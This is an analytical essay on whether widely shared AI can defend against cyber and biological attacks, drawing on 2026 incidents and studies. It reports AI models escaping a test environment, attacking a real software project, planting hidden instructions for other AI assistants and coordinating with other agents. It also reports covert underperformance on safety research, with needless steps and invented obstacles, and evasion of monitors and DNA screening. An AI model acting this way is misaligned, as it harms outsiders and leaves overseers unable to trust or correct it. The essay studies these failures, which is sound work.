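The search for flaws has continued, and on 19 November PHP's developers repaired another 18, seven of them critical. A security company had found one of the critical flaws with AI. IPinfo notes that most owners can cope with one emergency every few months, but those who ignored the October repair now had another 18 to install.

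### The Hugging Face incident

The best argument for letting everyone have powerful models comes from a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An AI agent broke into its internal systems and spent a weekend moving between them. Days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was running on OpenAI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and they had escaped the test environment to look for the test answers.

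Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to respond to the intrusion. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine alerts, raised the alarm. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a record of more than 17,000 events. They sent the record to leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

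Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, so the passwords and other secrets in the record never left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The attacking models ran without the filters that restricted the defenders' models. Any rule that depends on users obeying it, or on filters that can't tell who is asking, can burden honest people more than attackers. *When guardrails go wrong* (2026) adds that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models then refused to help the defenders, and an open model helped them instead. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

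Zuckerberg cites the incident too, as an example of companies relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". But Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack and doesn't credit it with any repairs. The company also says AI detected the intrusion before the closed models refused anything. Its staff also had to change the alarm system so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

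The incident shows that defenders need a model that will work in an emergency, but not that everybody needs an unrestricted one. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access through a programme for vetted defenders, and such programmes could in principle solve the problem without giving attackers the same help. Hugging Face says that its experience is no argument against safety measures on closed models, and advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

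But Hugging Face got that access only after the attack, even though it is one of the best-known companies in AI. A regional water company might wait weeks for approval, or not know to apply. It could start using an open-weight model at once if it had the computers and someone who knew how to use them. That is a real advantage, but the next attacker can download GLM-5.2 too.

### Who would update every system

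AI has so far helped least with installing repairs, but in principle it could do much more. An agent could install repairs overnight, test the website afterwards, and undo the change if something breaks. It could also rewrite old websites to run on supported versions of PHP, which few owners would pay a programmer to do. If Zuckerberg's personal agents did this for everyone by default, his prediction would be much more plausible.

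IPinfo's data support part of this. Servers got the repair when someone other than the owner did the work, as a good agent would. But the hosting companies did it by looking after thousands of websites centrally, which is almost the opposite of each person looking after their own. Access to AI won't help a server that its owner has forgotten, because nobody will tell an agent to look after it. If most of the protection comes from a few companies that update everyone's software automatically, a single mistake or break-in at one of them could affect all its customers at once.

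Owners sometimes have good reasons to delay a patch, because it can break a system that was working. IPinfo cites a US intelligence official who said that patching had kept some of the National Security Agency's systems from restarting during an outage in November. A hospital can't let an agent experiment on the computers in intensive care, even if a blogger can risk an hour offline. Agents will have to become very reliable before the most important organisations let them install patches unsupervised.

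Zuckerberg expects the problem to disappear once superintelligence makes most of the world's code "verifiably secure". Mathematical proofs that a program behaves as intended could reduce the number of flaws, which would bring the stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory that favours defenders much closer. But the proofs would have to cover the right things, and somebody would still have to replace the old code. IT-Administrator reports that about 1.6 million PHP services still run a version from 2019.

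Most of these are probably small websites, and losing them would not be a catastrophe. The machines that control physical equipment matter more. In October 2026 attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets. IPinfo found that the number of one manufacturer's control panels reachable from the internet in France fell from 1,324 to 131 within about a month, because owners disconnected them rather than updating them. When researchers then published six new flaws in the manufacturer's newer controllers, the number hardly changed.

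Disconnecting a fridge from the internet requires no AI, and it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Power network operators can't disconnect everything, but they are few enough for outsiders to help each one directly. Zuckerberg proposes something like this for the near term: AI companies would lend the government engineers and early versions of their models to secure critical systems. This is more convincing than waiting for everyone's AI to update every system, and it depends on a few organisations doing their jobs well rather than on everybody having the same tools.

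## Biological attacks: when the attacker picks the means and strikes first

Critics of distributed defence often use biology as an example, partly because a vaccine maker has to produce a million doses and find people to inject them, while a software company can copy one repair to a million machines in an afternoon.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio argues that good AIs may not beat bad ones even if good people outnumber bad people. He thinks the outcome depends on the offence–defence balance, and a rogue AI could choose a kind of attack that favours the attacker. His leading example is a biological weapon, which the AI could develop "in silence" and release all at once. The disease would then spread exponentially while defenders looked for a cure.

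The attacker in this scenario can choose any means, strikes by surprise, and benefits from a long delay before anyone has a cure. Different defences reduce each of these advantages, so it helps to test the advantages separately.

Bengio also says that armies have rarely used such weapons because they can't be sure the disease won't spread back to their own side, and even if they had a cure, the pathogen might mutate. An AI that wanted to kill everyone wouldn't care, and neither would the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. But fear of infection can't be the only reason, because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person and armies have hardly ever used that either. Biological weapons are also unreliable and difficult to make, which would hold back a rogue AI too, at least while it needed people to do its laboratory work.

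### Choosing the means

Suppose a country faces ten kinds of attack and stops 99% of attempts at nine of them, but only 60% at the tenth. That is an average of about 95%, but attackers who know about the weak spot will all choose the tenth kind and succeed 40% of the time. More defenders help only if they work on that kind. If it is biological, fewer people can help, because far more people can look for software flaws at home than can test a vaccine there.

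Real attackers have less choice than this. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had to settle for nerve gas. How much choice AI gives attackers therefore depends on how much it helps them in the laboratory.

The largest experiment on this question took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Righetti, who made the estimates of bioterrorism risk described earlier, was one of the researchers.

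Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. Their five tasks, such as growing human cells and producing a harmless virus, together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

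AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure. The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five tasks, but each of those differences could be due to chance. They also got further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

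If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent stages, a complete plan would be more than five times as likely to work. The trial gives little support for such a large effect. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimates only a 1.3-fold improvement, and that estimate is also very uncertain.

The participants' experience suggests why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a demonstration than to follow written instructions. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

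So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so real beginners would probably do worse. But the models in the trial were about a year and a half older than the current ones.

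Results from work done entirely on a computer are more worrying. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that early studies by OpenAI and the research institute RAND found no significant benefit from AI in planning an attack. But in a 2026 study of biology tasks on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists two other laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions.

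A more recent trial adds little evidence. The AI company Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than the existing model Kimi K3 did (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The participants did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the sample was small and included one extreme result, so the trial can't rule out such help.

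### How Anthropic rates its models

Anthropic has defined two thresholds for assessing its models. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use known types of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

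Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 designation is a precaution, since the company has said it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, hadn't reached CB-2 either.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model for 16 hours to plan research on either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. He doubts that this method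 would reveal a sudden jump in advance, and he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its mind.

That would be useful to know, because the models seem to be getting closer. In June 2026 Anthropic said its decision about an earlier model, Mythos 5, was much less clear than its previous decisions. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources.

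How much an attacker gains from AI seems to depend heavily on existing expertise. When specialists tested Mythos 5.1, the people who caught its mistakes were mostly those who knew how to challenge it, and others carried the mistakes forward. A trained scientist or a state programme may therefore gain more from AI than an angry amateur. This is reassuring about the number of attackers, but it also means that AI may help most those who were already the most dangerous.

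The specialists also found the model very strong at choosing a scenario and planning logistics, which is the help an attacker needs to pick the best means. But it rarely came up with anything new, and it kept returning to the same design however the specialists worded their requests. If attackers all relied on it, defenders with the same model might be able to guess what the attackers would try.

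### Surprise

Growing cells takes about as long for an attacker as for a vaccine maker, and AI can't do much to speed it up for either. But the attacker does the slow work before the release, while the vaccine maker can't start on a new disease until someone detects it.

The table shows how much this costs. It starts with 100 infected people and assumes that the total doubles at a steady rate.

| Day | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 20 days |
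|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,400 | 280 |
| 60 | 410,000 | 800 |
| 100 | 105 million | 3,200 |

At the faster rate of spread, an attacker who started with ten times as many infections, spread across ten cities, would gain only about 17 days. The bigger problem would be that ten health departments had to trace contacts at once and couldn't lend each other staff.

In nuclear strategy, a successful first strike destroys the other side's ability to respond, but a pathogen can't do this overnight. On day 30, the laboratories, factories and hospitals are still open, and health officials who discover the outbreak that day face one sixty-fourth as many infections as they would on day 60. Early detection can therefore remove much of the advantage the attacker gained from surprise.

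Bengio may also overstate how secretly an attacker could prepare. A laboratory project requires equipment, materials and usually several people, and any of these can expose it. If the attacker uses a closed AI model, the company that runs it may also notice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned working scientists in five cases where their use of Claude could have supported weapons development, though Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

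This form of detection looks rather fragile. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. The same work could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature or create one. In another case, involving a different virus and a military research institute, users reached Claude through a platform that sent any request Claude refused to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities. This kind of detection also doesn't cover downloaded models, because no company sees what people ask them.

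### The delay before a cure

Covid-19 is the best guide to how long a vaccine takes when governments spend almost without limit. The table counts days from 11 January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | 2 | Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design |
| 16 March 2020 | 65 | First volunteer receives a dose |
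| 27 July 2020 | 198 | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large final trials |
| 9 November 2020 | 303 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works |
| 2 December 2020 | 326 | Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine |
| 31 December 2021 | 720 | More than half of the world's people have had a dose, but fewer than one in ten in low-income countries |

Designing the vaccine took two of the first 326 days. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days, even if a million people had used one. This is the main reason having many defenders helps less in biology. Designing a vaccine is a best-shot task, and a few skilled teams had already done it very quickly. The slow parts were making the doses, waiting to see whether vaccinated volunteers caught the disease less often than the others, and delivering the vaccine. Those steps require factories, nurses and time, which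 giving everyone AI does not directly supply.

Scientists designed the vaccine so quickly partly because they had studied related coronaviruses for years. They might have no such head start with an engineered pathogen. Even after four decades of work, there is still no vaccine against HIV.

Defenders also benefit from the models that Anthropic worries about. In one of its exercises, five biologists, some specialists and some general microbiologists, each worked with an AI expert and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. So AI can make many more people useful as planners, but someone would still have to carry out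 the plan by growing a resistant crop.

The current international target is to have a vaccine ready for a first authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of health authorities recognising a dangerous pathogen. Most people would therefore still be waiting for their dose on day 100. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, proposed the target in 2021, and the G7 governments backed it that June.

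Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that meeting the target of a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8 million more deaths from Covid-19. But if infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, more than 100 million people would already have caught the disease by day 100, so a vaccine can come in time only if something else slows the spread first.

Preparation greatly shortens the wait. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025, researchers began a vaccine trial four days later because they already had doses of a candidate vaccine. An attacker free to choose any disease would avoid those with such doses ready. But that might mean making something new, which is much harder. Even the best AI models don't yet seem able to replace the experts needed to do it.

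### Defences that do not wait for a cure

As CeSIA's example suggested, developing a virus may cost far less than developing a vaccine against it. But some defences are cheaper than a vaccine and can be ready before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

DNA screening is the earliest defense against a biological attack. A DNA supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This works only if nearly all suppliers do it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen voluntarily, and by the group's own estimate they make up about 80% of the market. In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

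Most governments let suppliers decide whether to screen orders. The 2024 US rules applied only to buyers with federal funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace them. A 2026 open letter, cited in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), supports making both screening and record-keeping mandatory. AI may also make screening easier to evade. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 could design DNA that got past some of the checks, though it met all the test's requirements for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that success on this test is strong evidence that the DNA would work.

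Only one laboratory has to notice an outbreak early, as long as officials act on its warning. Infected people shed traces of many viruses into sewage, often before they see a doctor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national wastewater programme in September 2020, and it grew to more than a thousand sites. It tests mainly for a list of viruses, such as influenza and measles, and an engineered virus might not be on the list. To find a virus that isn't, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in its samples and look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common from week to week. Only much smaller networks do this so far. AI could help with the search, but only where samples are being collected.

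A good respirator protects the person wearing it even if nobody else has one, which probably makes it the closest thing in biology to a hospital patching its own computers. A standard N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of airborne particles in laboratory tests, whatever the particles contain. In an extreme epidemic, the people who most need respirators are those who can't stay at home, such as nurses, power engineers and lorry drivers. Somebody has to buy the respirators in advance, and in March 2020 US officials estimated that their stockpile held about 1% of what a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would make a large stockpile cheaper, but governments have mostly planned for health workers and much less for the others who can't stay at home.

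Cleaner indoor air depends on building owners. Doubling the supply of clean air in a room roughly halves the amount of virus that people breathe in from an infected person across the room. Owners can do this with ventilation, filters or ultraviolet lamps that kill germs, none of which require the people in the room to do anything. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a voluntary standard for controlling airborne infection in July 2023. An owner who follows it pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom the building's visitors would otherwise have infected.

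None of these measures has to be perfect. If each infected person would normally infect three others, cleaner air that cut transmission by 40% would reduce that number to 1.8, and the outbreak would still grow. If respirators then halved the number to 0.9, the outbreak would shrink even without a vaccine. If the two measures only slowed the spread, they would still give vaccine makers more time.

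An attacker could respond by choosing a disease that doesn't spread through the air. Many countries already have defences against such diseases, including clean water, food inspection and mosquito control. Airborne diseases are harder to defend against because people have to share air with others at work and on trains.

### Zuckerberg's plan for biology

In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about cyberattacks. He writes that there are few precedents for judging the danger. He says bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks.

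He is right about the record, but his explanation is less comforting than it sounds. The people who would cause a catastrophe mostly aren't after money, and the difficulty of an attack has probably also protected the world, which AI could change by making attacks easier. Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having both money and scientists, and only about one in seventeen of Hong and colleagues' participants completed the core tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

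He mainly wants government to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge, and to help develop cures and vaccines faster. That includes streamlining how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators test and approve them. He also wants AI companies to keep reducing the biological risks of their own models.

Controlling materials is a good idea because it can stop an attack before the release, when the attacker has not yet gained anything from surprise. Faster vaccine approval would help less than it seems to. The FDA authorised Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the company applied, so skipping the review would have saved only three weeks. To save months, regulators would have to accept shorter trials and less evidence that the vaccines were safe and effective. That might be worth it in a terrible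 epidemic.

Wroe, writing in Open Forum, is only partly right that Zuckerberg "exempted biological threats from his balance-of-power strategy". Zuckerberg does name bioterrorism alongside cyberattacks when he says that defenders must always have more power and resources than bad actors. But he also argues that giving people scientific capabilities should reduce the risks over the long term, and that the answer to dangerous discoveries is to speed up science. So he still expects widely shared AI to make people safer from biological attacks eventually.

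Wroe is right about the near term. Zuckerberg says that many people with AI will find and repair the flaws that computer attacks exploit. He describes no equivalent for an epidemic, and relies on governments to control materials and on companies to make their models less dangerous. Both are restrictions that a few institutions apply to everyone else, the kind of protection he warns against elsewhere in the essay.

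His long-term answer would be most convincing if faster science produced defences that work against almost any pathogen, such as vaccines for whole families of viruses or very cheap ways to clean air. Such defences would leave an attacker with fewer good choices and would already be in place on the day of the release. If faster science only sped up the design of each new vaccine, most of the delay would remain, and the same science could help attackers design new pathogens. Until the broader defences exist, his plan depends heavily on controlling materials, but in most countries DNA suppliers can still decide whether to screen their orders.

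## Whether well-meaning owners will have AI that defends them

Bengio's argument about biological weapons assumes that the good AIs will try to protect people, but earlier in the same 2024 essay he doubts that an owner's goodwill is enough to make an AI behave morally. That doubt is an objection to the third premise of distributed defence, that the defenders' AI will do what they want.

Developers design how an AI learns but don't directly choose what it learns, and owners can't write down every limit they expect it to respect. Bengio argues that unwritten limits do little harm when the AI can easily reach its goal within them, but that otherwise it is likely to find a solution that fits the wording of its instructions and not their intent. Suppose a hospital tells its agent to recover patient records after an attack. The agent will restore a good backup if there is one, but otherwise it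 may break into the computers of a supplier that holds a copy. If Bengio is right, an AI is least dependable on the hard tasks that defenders most need help with.

### What daily use can show

Zuckerberg replies that billions of people will adopt only agents they can trust, so wide adoption would show that developers had solved the problem. In the essay Meta published, he complains about a model that wouldn't help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school, on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. A customer who meets such a refusal can switch to a competitor.

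Mass use reveals some rare faults. If a billion people each give their agent one task a day, a fault that affects one task in a million will appear a thousand times a day. But people will find a fault only if the situation that triggers it comes up and someone can see the fault. An individual owner learns much less. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, and this estimate applies only to tasks like the ones the agent has already done.

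A customer who judges AI models only by ordinary coding work could trust the wrong one. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra completed an attack on outsiders' software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

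OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the opposite result for difficult or impossible tasks. In OpenAI's test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the conflict, because Astra attacked far less in AISI's exercises when the researchers told it that anything not listed was off limits. Astra also often recognises that it is being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra independently, thought this made its own results much less useful. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what Astra would do in a real emergency.

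Companies also sell models before they have solved alignment. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". Zuckerberg could reply that companies do sometimes hold back a model that customers shouldn't trust. Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* reports that later that month OpenAI withheld Astra 6.1 because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope or describe its own work accurately. But OpenAI's staff found those faults by testing for them, before customers could find them.

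### When the agent quietly does less

Zuckerberg's reply works worst for faults that users can't see. AISI had already looked for one such fault, the sabotage of safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage by four earlier models, though two of them often openly refused to do the work. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers began to notice that Astra was abandoning working solutions, adding unnecessary preliminary steps and reporting obstacles that didn't exist, all of which are harder to spot than an open refusal.

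IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes a test in which OpenAI researchers took the same code and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. They then graded Astra's work against a checklist it couldn't see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Sol showed almost no difference between the two.

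OpenAI then removed various kinds of run to see what explained the gap.

| Runs counted | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where Astra's written reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap is therefore associated with ethical doubts, although Astra seldom wrote that it had decided to do less. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI saying that its automated misbehaviour monitors didn't flag most of the sessions where staff had noticed the problem.

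This is a risk for defenders because their work often looks suspicious. They handle attack code and sometimes write it to check that a repair works. In one case that OpenAI published, Astra narrowed its analysis of how to exploit software flaws without making that clear to the user. When closed models openly refused to help Hugging Face, its staff knew at once that they needed another model. But an OpenAI researcher who used Astra to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days before switching to another model. A hospital under attack may not have that much time. Its managers would also naturally tell an agent to be careful, and in OpenAI's test such an instruction made the gap 50% larger.

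The effect was much rarer in everyday use. In OpenAI's records of its own staff's work, Astra explicitly decided to do less without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related tasks, compared with 0.11% of capabilities tasks. If the higher rate applied independently to each of a hundred steps in responding to an attack, there would be a 22% chance of at least one such decision. These rates exclude any times when Astra did less without writing it down.

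OpenAI didn't test how well Astra defends a network or plans a response to an epidemic. Some of the safety work it did test involved tasks a model might reasonably refuse, such as training another model to evade monitors. The company found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. A cautious model might also do worse work for attackers, perhaps by a larger margin than for defenders. That would help defenders, at least until attackers retrained an open-weight model to remove its caution.

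### When the agent does too much

In AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 had the opposite fault. It tried so hard to complete its task that it attacked a real software project. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the project's maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. They stopped the replay just before the model submitted its malicious code and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about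 the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. It often had poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants.

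Mythos 5 was an unusually bad case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models. But six of the seven models in AISI's replays, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the comparison, which never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. AISI's results for Astra also show that newer models have not improved across the board.

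Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity found four earlier break-ins to outside systems and nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give the risk, because many of the records cover models that couldn't reach the internet and so couldn't attack anyone on it. All four break-ins happened during hacking exercises, without the models' usual cyber safeguards. AISI likewise knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

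Nothing in AISI's test suggests that a defender's agent would turn on its owner. None of the agents attacked AISI's own systems or tried to break out of the protected environment they ran in. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, so an owner who foresees the problem can usually prevent it. But few owners will have thought of everything before an emergency.

The incident is more troubling for Zuckerberg's definition of alignment as sharing the user's goals, because an agent that attacks a stranger's project to finish its user's task is, in a sense, pursuing the user's goal. The user may never find out, and the stranger isn't a customer. Zuckerberg does say that agents need legal and safety boundaries, but his argument from adoption gives no reason to expect them. People will abandon an agent that betrays them, but they have much less reason to abandon one that gets results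 by harming other people. A billion such agents could do a lot of damage while each served its owner well.

### Permission to defend

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that defenders might still fail even if developers fix both faults and every defender has an honest, obedient agent. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop out-of-control ones. One reason is that people wouldn't trust the good AGIs with enough power, and an obedient AI can use only the power its owners give it.

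PHP2Shell shows how this could happen. The owners of millions of servers didn't install the repair. An AI that knew how to exploit the flaw could in principle have used it to enter each server and repair it. An attacker's AI could get in the same way without permission, but a defender's AI would need permission from millions of owners, many of whom had forgotten that the server existed.

People have good reasons to withhold that permission. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a program that spread between Windows computers through a known flaw. It deleted Blaster, a harmful program that used the same flaw, and tried to install Microsoft's repair. Welchia's traffic clogged networks, including the one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Whoever wrote it may have meant well, but no owner had agreed to it and nobody was responsible for fixing what it broke.

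Byrnes also cites limited resources, attackers' advantage, and the need to stop dangerous AGIs before anyone builds them. He doubts that better cybersecurity or international coordination would solve these problems. The options he thinks could work are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct or switch off, or building a vast defence system after an AI catastrophe. He considers all of them unlikely. An AGI that nobody can correct wouldn't have to wait for permission, but Mythos 5 showed on a small scale what can go wrong when an AI decides for itself whom it may attack.

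Byrnes may be too pessimistic about ordinary ways of getting permission, because people can give it in advance. The hosting companies that repaired PHP for their customers didn't have to ask each one, because managing updates was already part of the service. Power companies and hospitals could similarly decide beforehand which actions an agent may take during an attack, such as disconnecting machines or blocking traffic, and which still need a person's approval. Some attacks spread too fast for anyone to ask permission once they start. In January 2003, a program called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes.

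### Obeying the law

An AI that obeys the law while helping a defender has fewer options than one that breaks the law for an attacker. An owner can authorise an AI to act only on the owner's own machines. In the United States and Britain, it is generally a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorisation, even to stop an attack coming from it. Vaccine developers also need consent from volunteers and approval from regulators, which someone building a biological weapon does not need.

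The usual reply is that police forces have the same handicap and still work. They must follow laws that criminals ignore, such as needing a warrant to search a house, yet most people in most countries can sleep without a guard at the door. The law can also allow unusual measures when they are needed. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' backdoors from hundreds of privately owned American email servers without asking the owners first. This came more than five weeks after Microsoft had released fixes for the flaws that let the hackers in, which is fast for a court case but slow for a computer attack. The FBI also didn't fix the flaws.

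American police solve little more than half of murders, and the country still functions. That success rate would not be enough against engineered epidemics, so the comparison with policing is more reassuring about most computer attacks.

Lawful defenders also have the advantage of cooperating openly, whereas criminals have to find help in secret, among people who may cheat or inform on them. Defenders can advertise for staff, buy computing power under their own names, publish repairs and call the police. A hospital will hand its network logs to a security company largely because it expects the company to obey the law. After the July incident, GitHub, which hosted the software project, helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI and Anthropic then shared the records and compared findings.

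This advantage may be smaller against rogue AI. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Copies of one model may cooperate more easily than strangers in a criminal gang.

### When most defenders use the same few models

If most defenders rely on a few models from the same companies, one change in training can affect them all. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, Astra's gap between safety and capabilities work grew from close to zero to six percentage points. OpenAI did not intend this and has not identified the exact cause. If hospitals, banks and power companies had all moved from Sol to Astra in the same month, their agents would have acquired the same hidden weakness.

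An attacker can exploit this by using their own account or a downloaded copy of the defenders' model to try different versions of an attack until one gets past it. Mythos 5 tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. If most programmers used the same assistant, a message that fooled it once could fool it almost everywhere, which would be a common-cause failure.

Defenders can also lose access to a shared model that still works. Kumari reports that in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access to both. The government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, but at first only a limited group of approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back. An organisation that had built its defences around the model would have needed a substitute during those weeks.

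Zuckerberg partly agrees. He thinks the balance of power would be stronger with several leading developers whose models have different values and can check each other. But he also wants Meta to supply personal agents to billions of people. Even if each agent pursued its owner's goals, agents running on the same underlying model could all miss the same attack.

Using several companies' models helps, but it's hard to say how much. Models differed widely in how often they attacked in Anthropic's replays, which suggests that they don't all fail in the same situations, and the OpenAI researcher who was stuck with Astra made rapid progress after changing models. But when AISI's researchers asked whether the maintainer was a real person, every model they tested gave some invalid reasons for thinking he wasn't. So two models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. The only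 way to find out is to give both the same attacks and see whether they miss the same ones.

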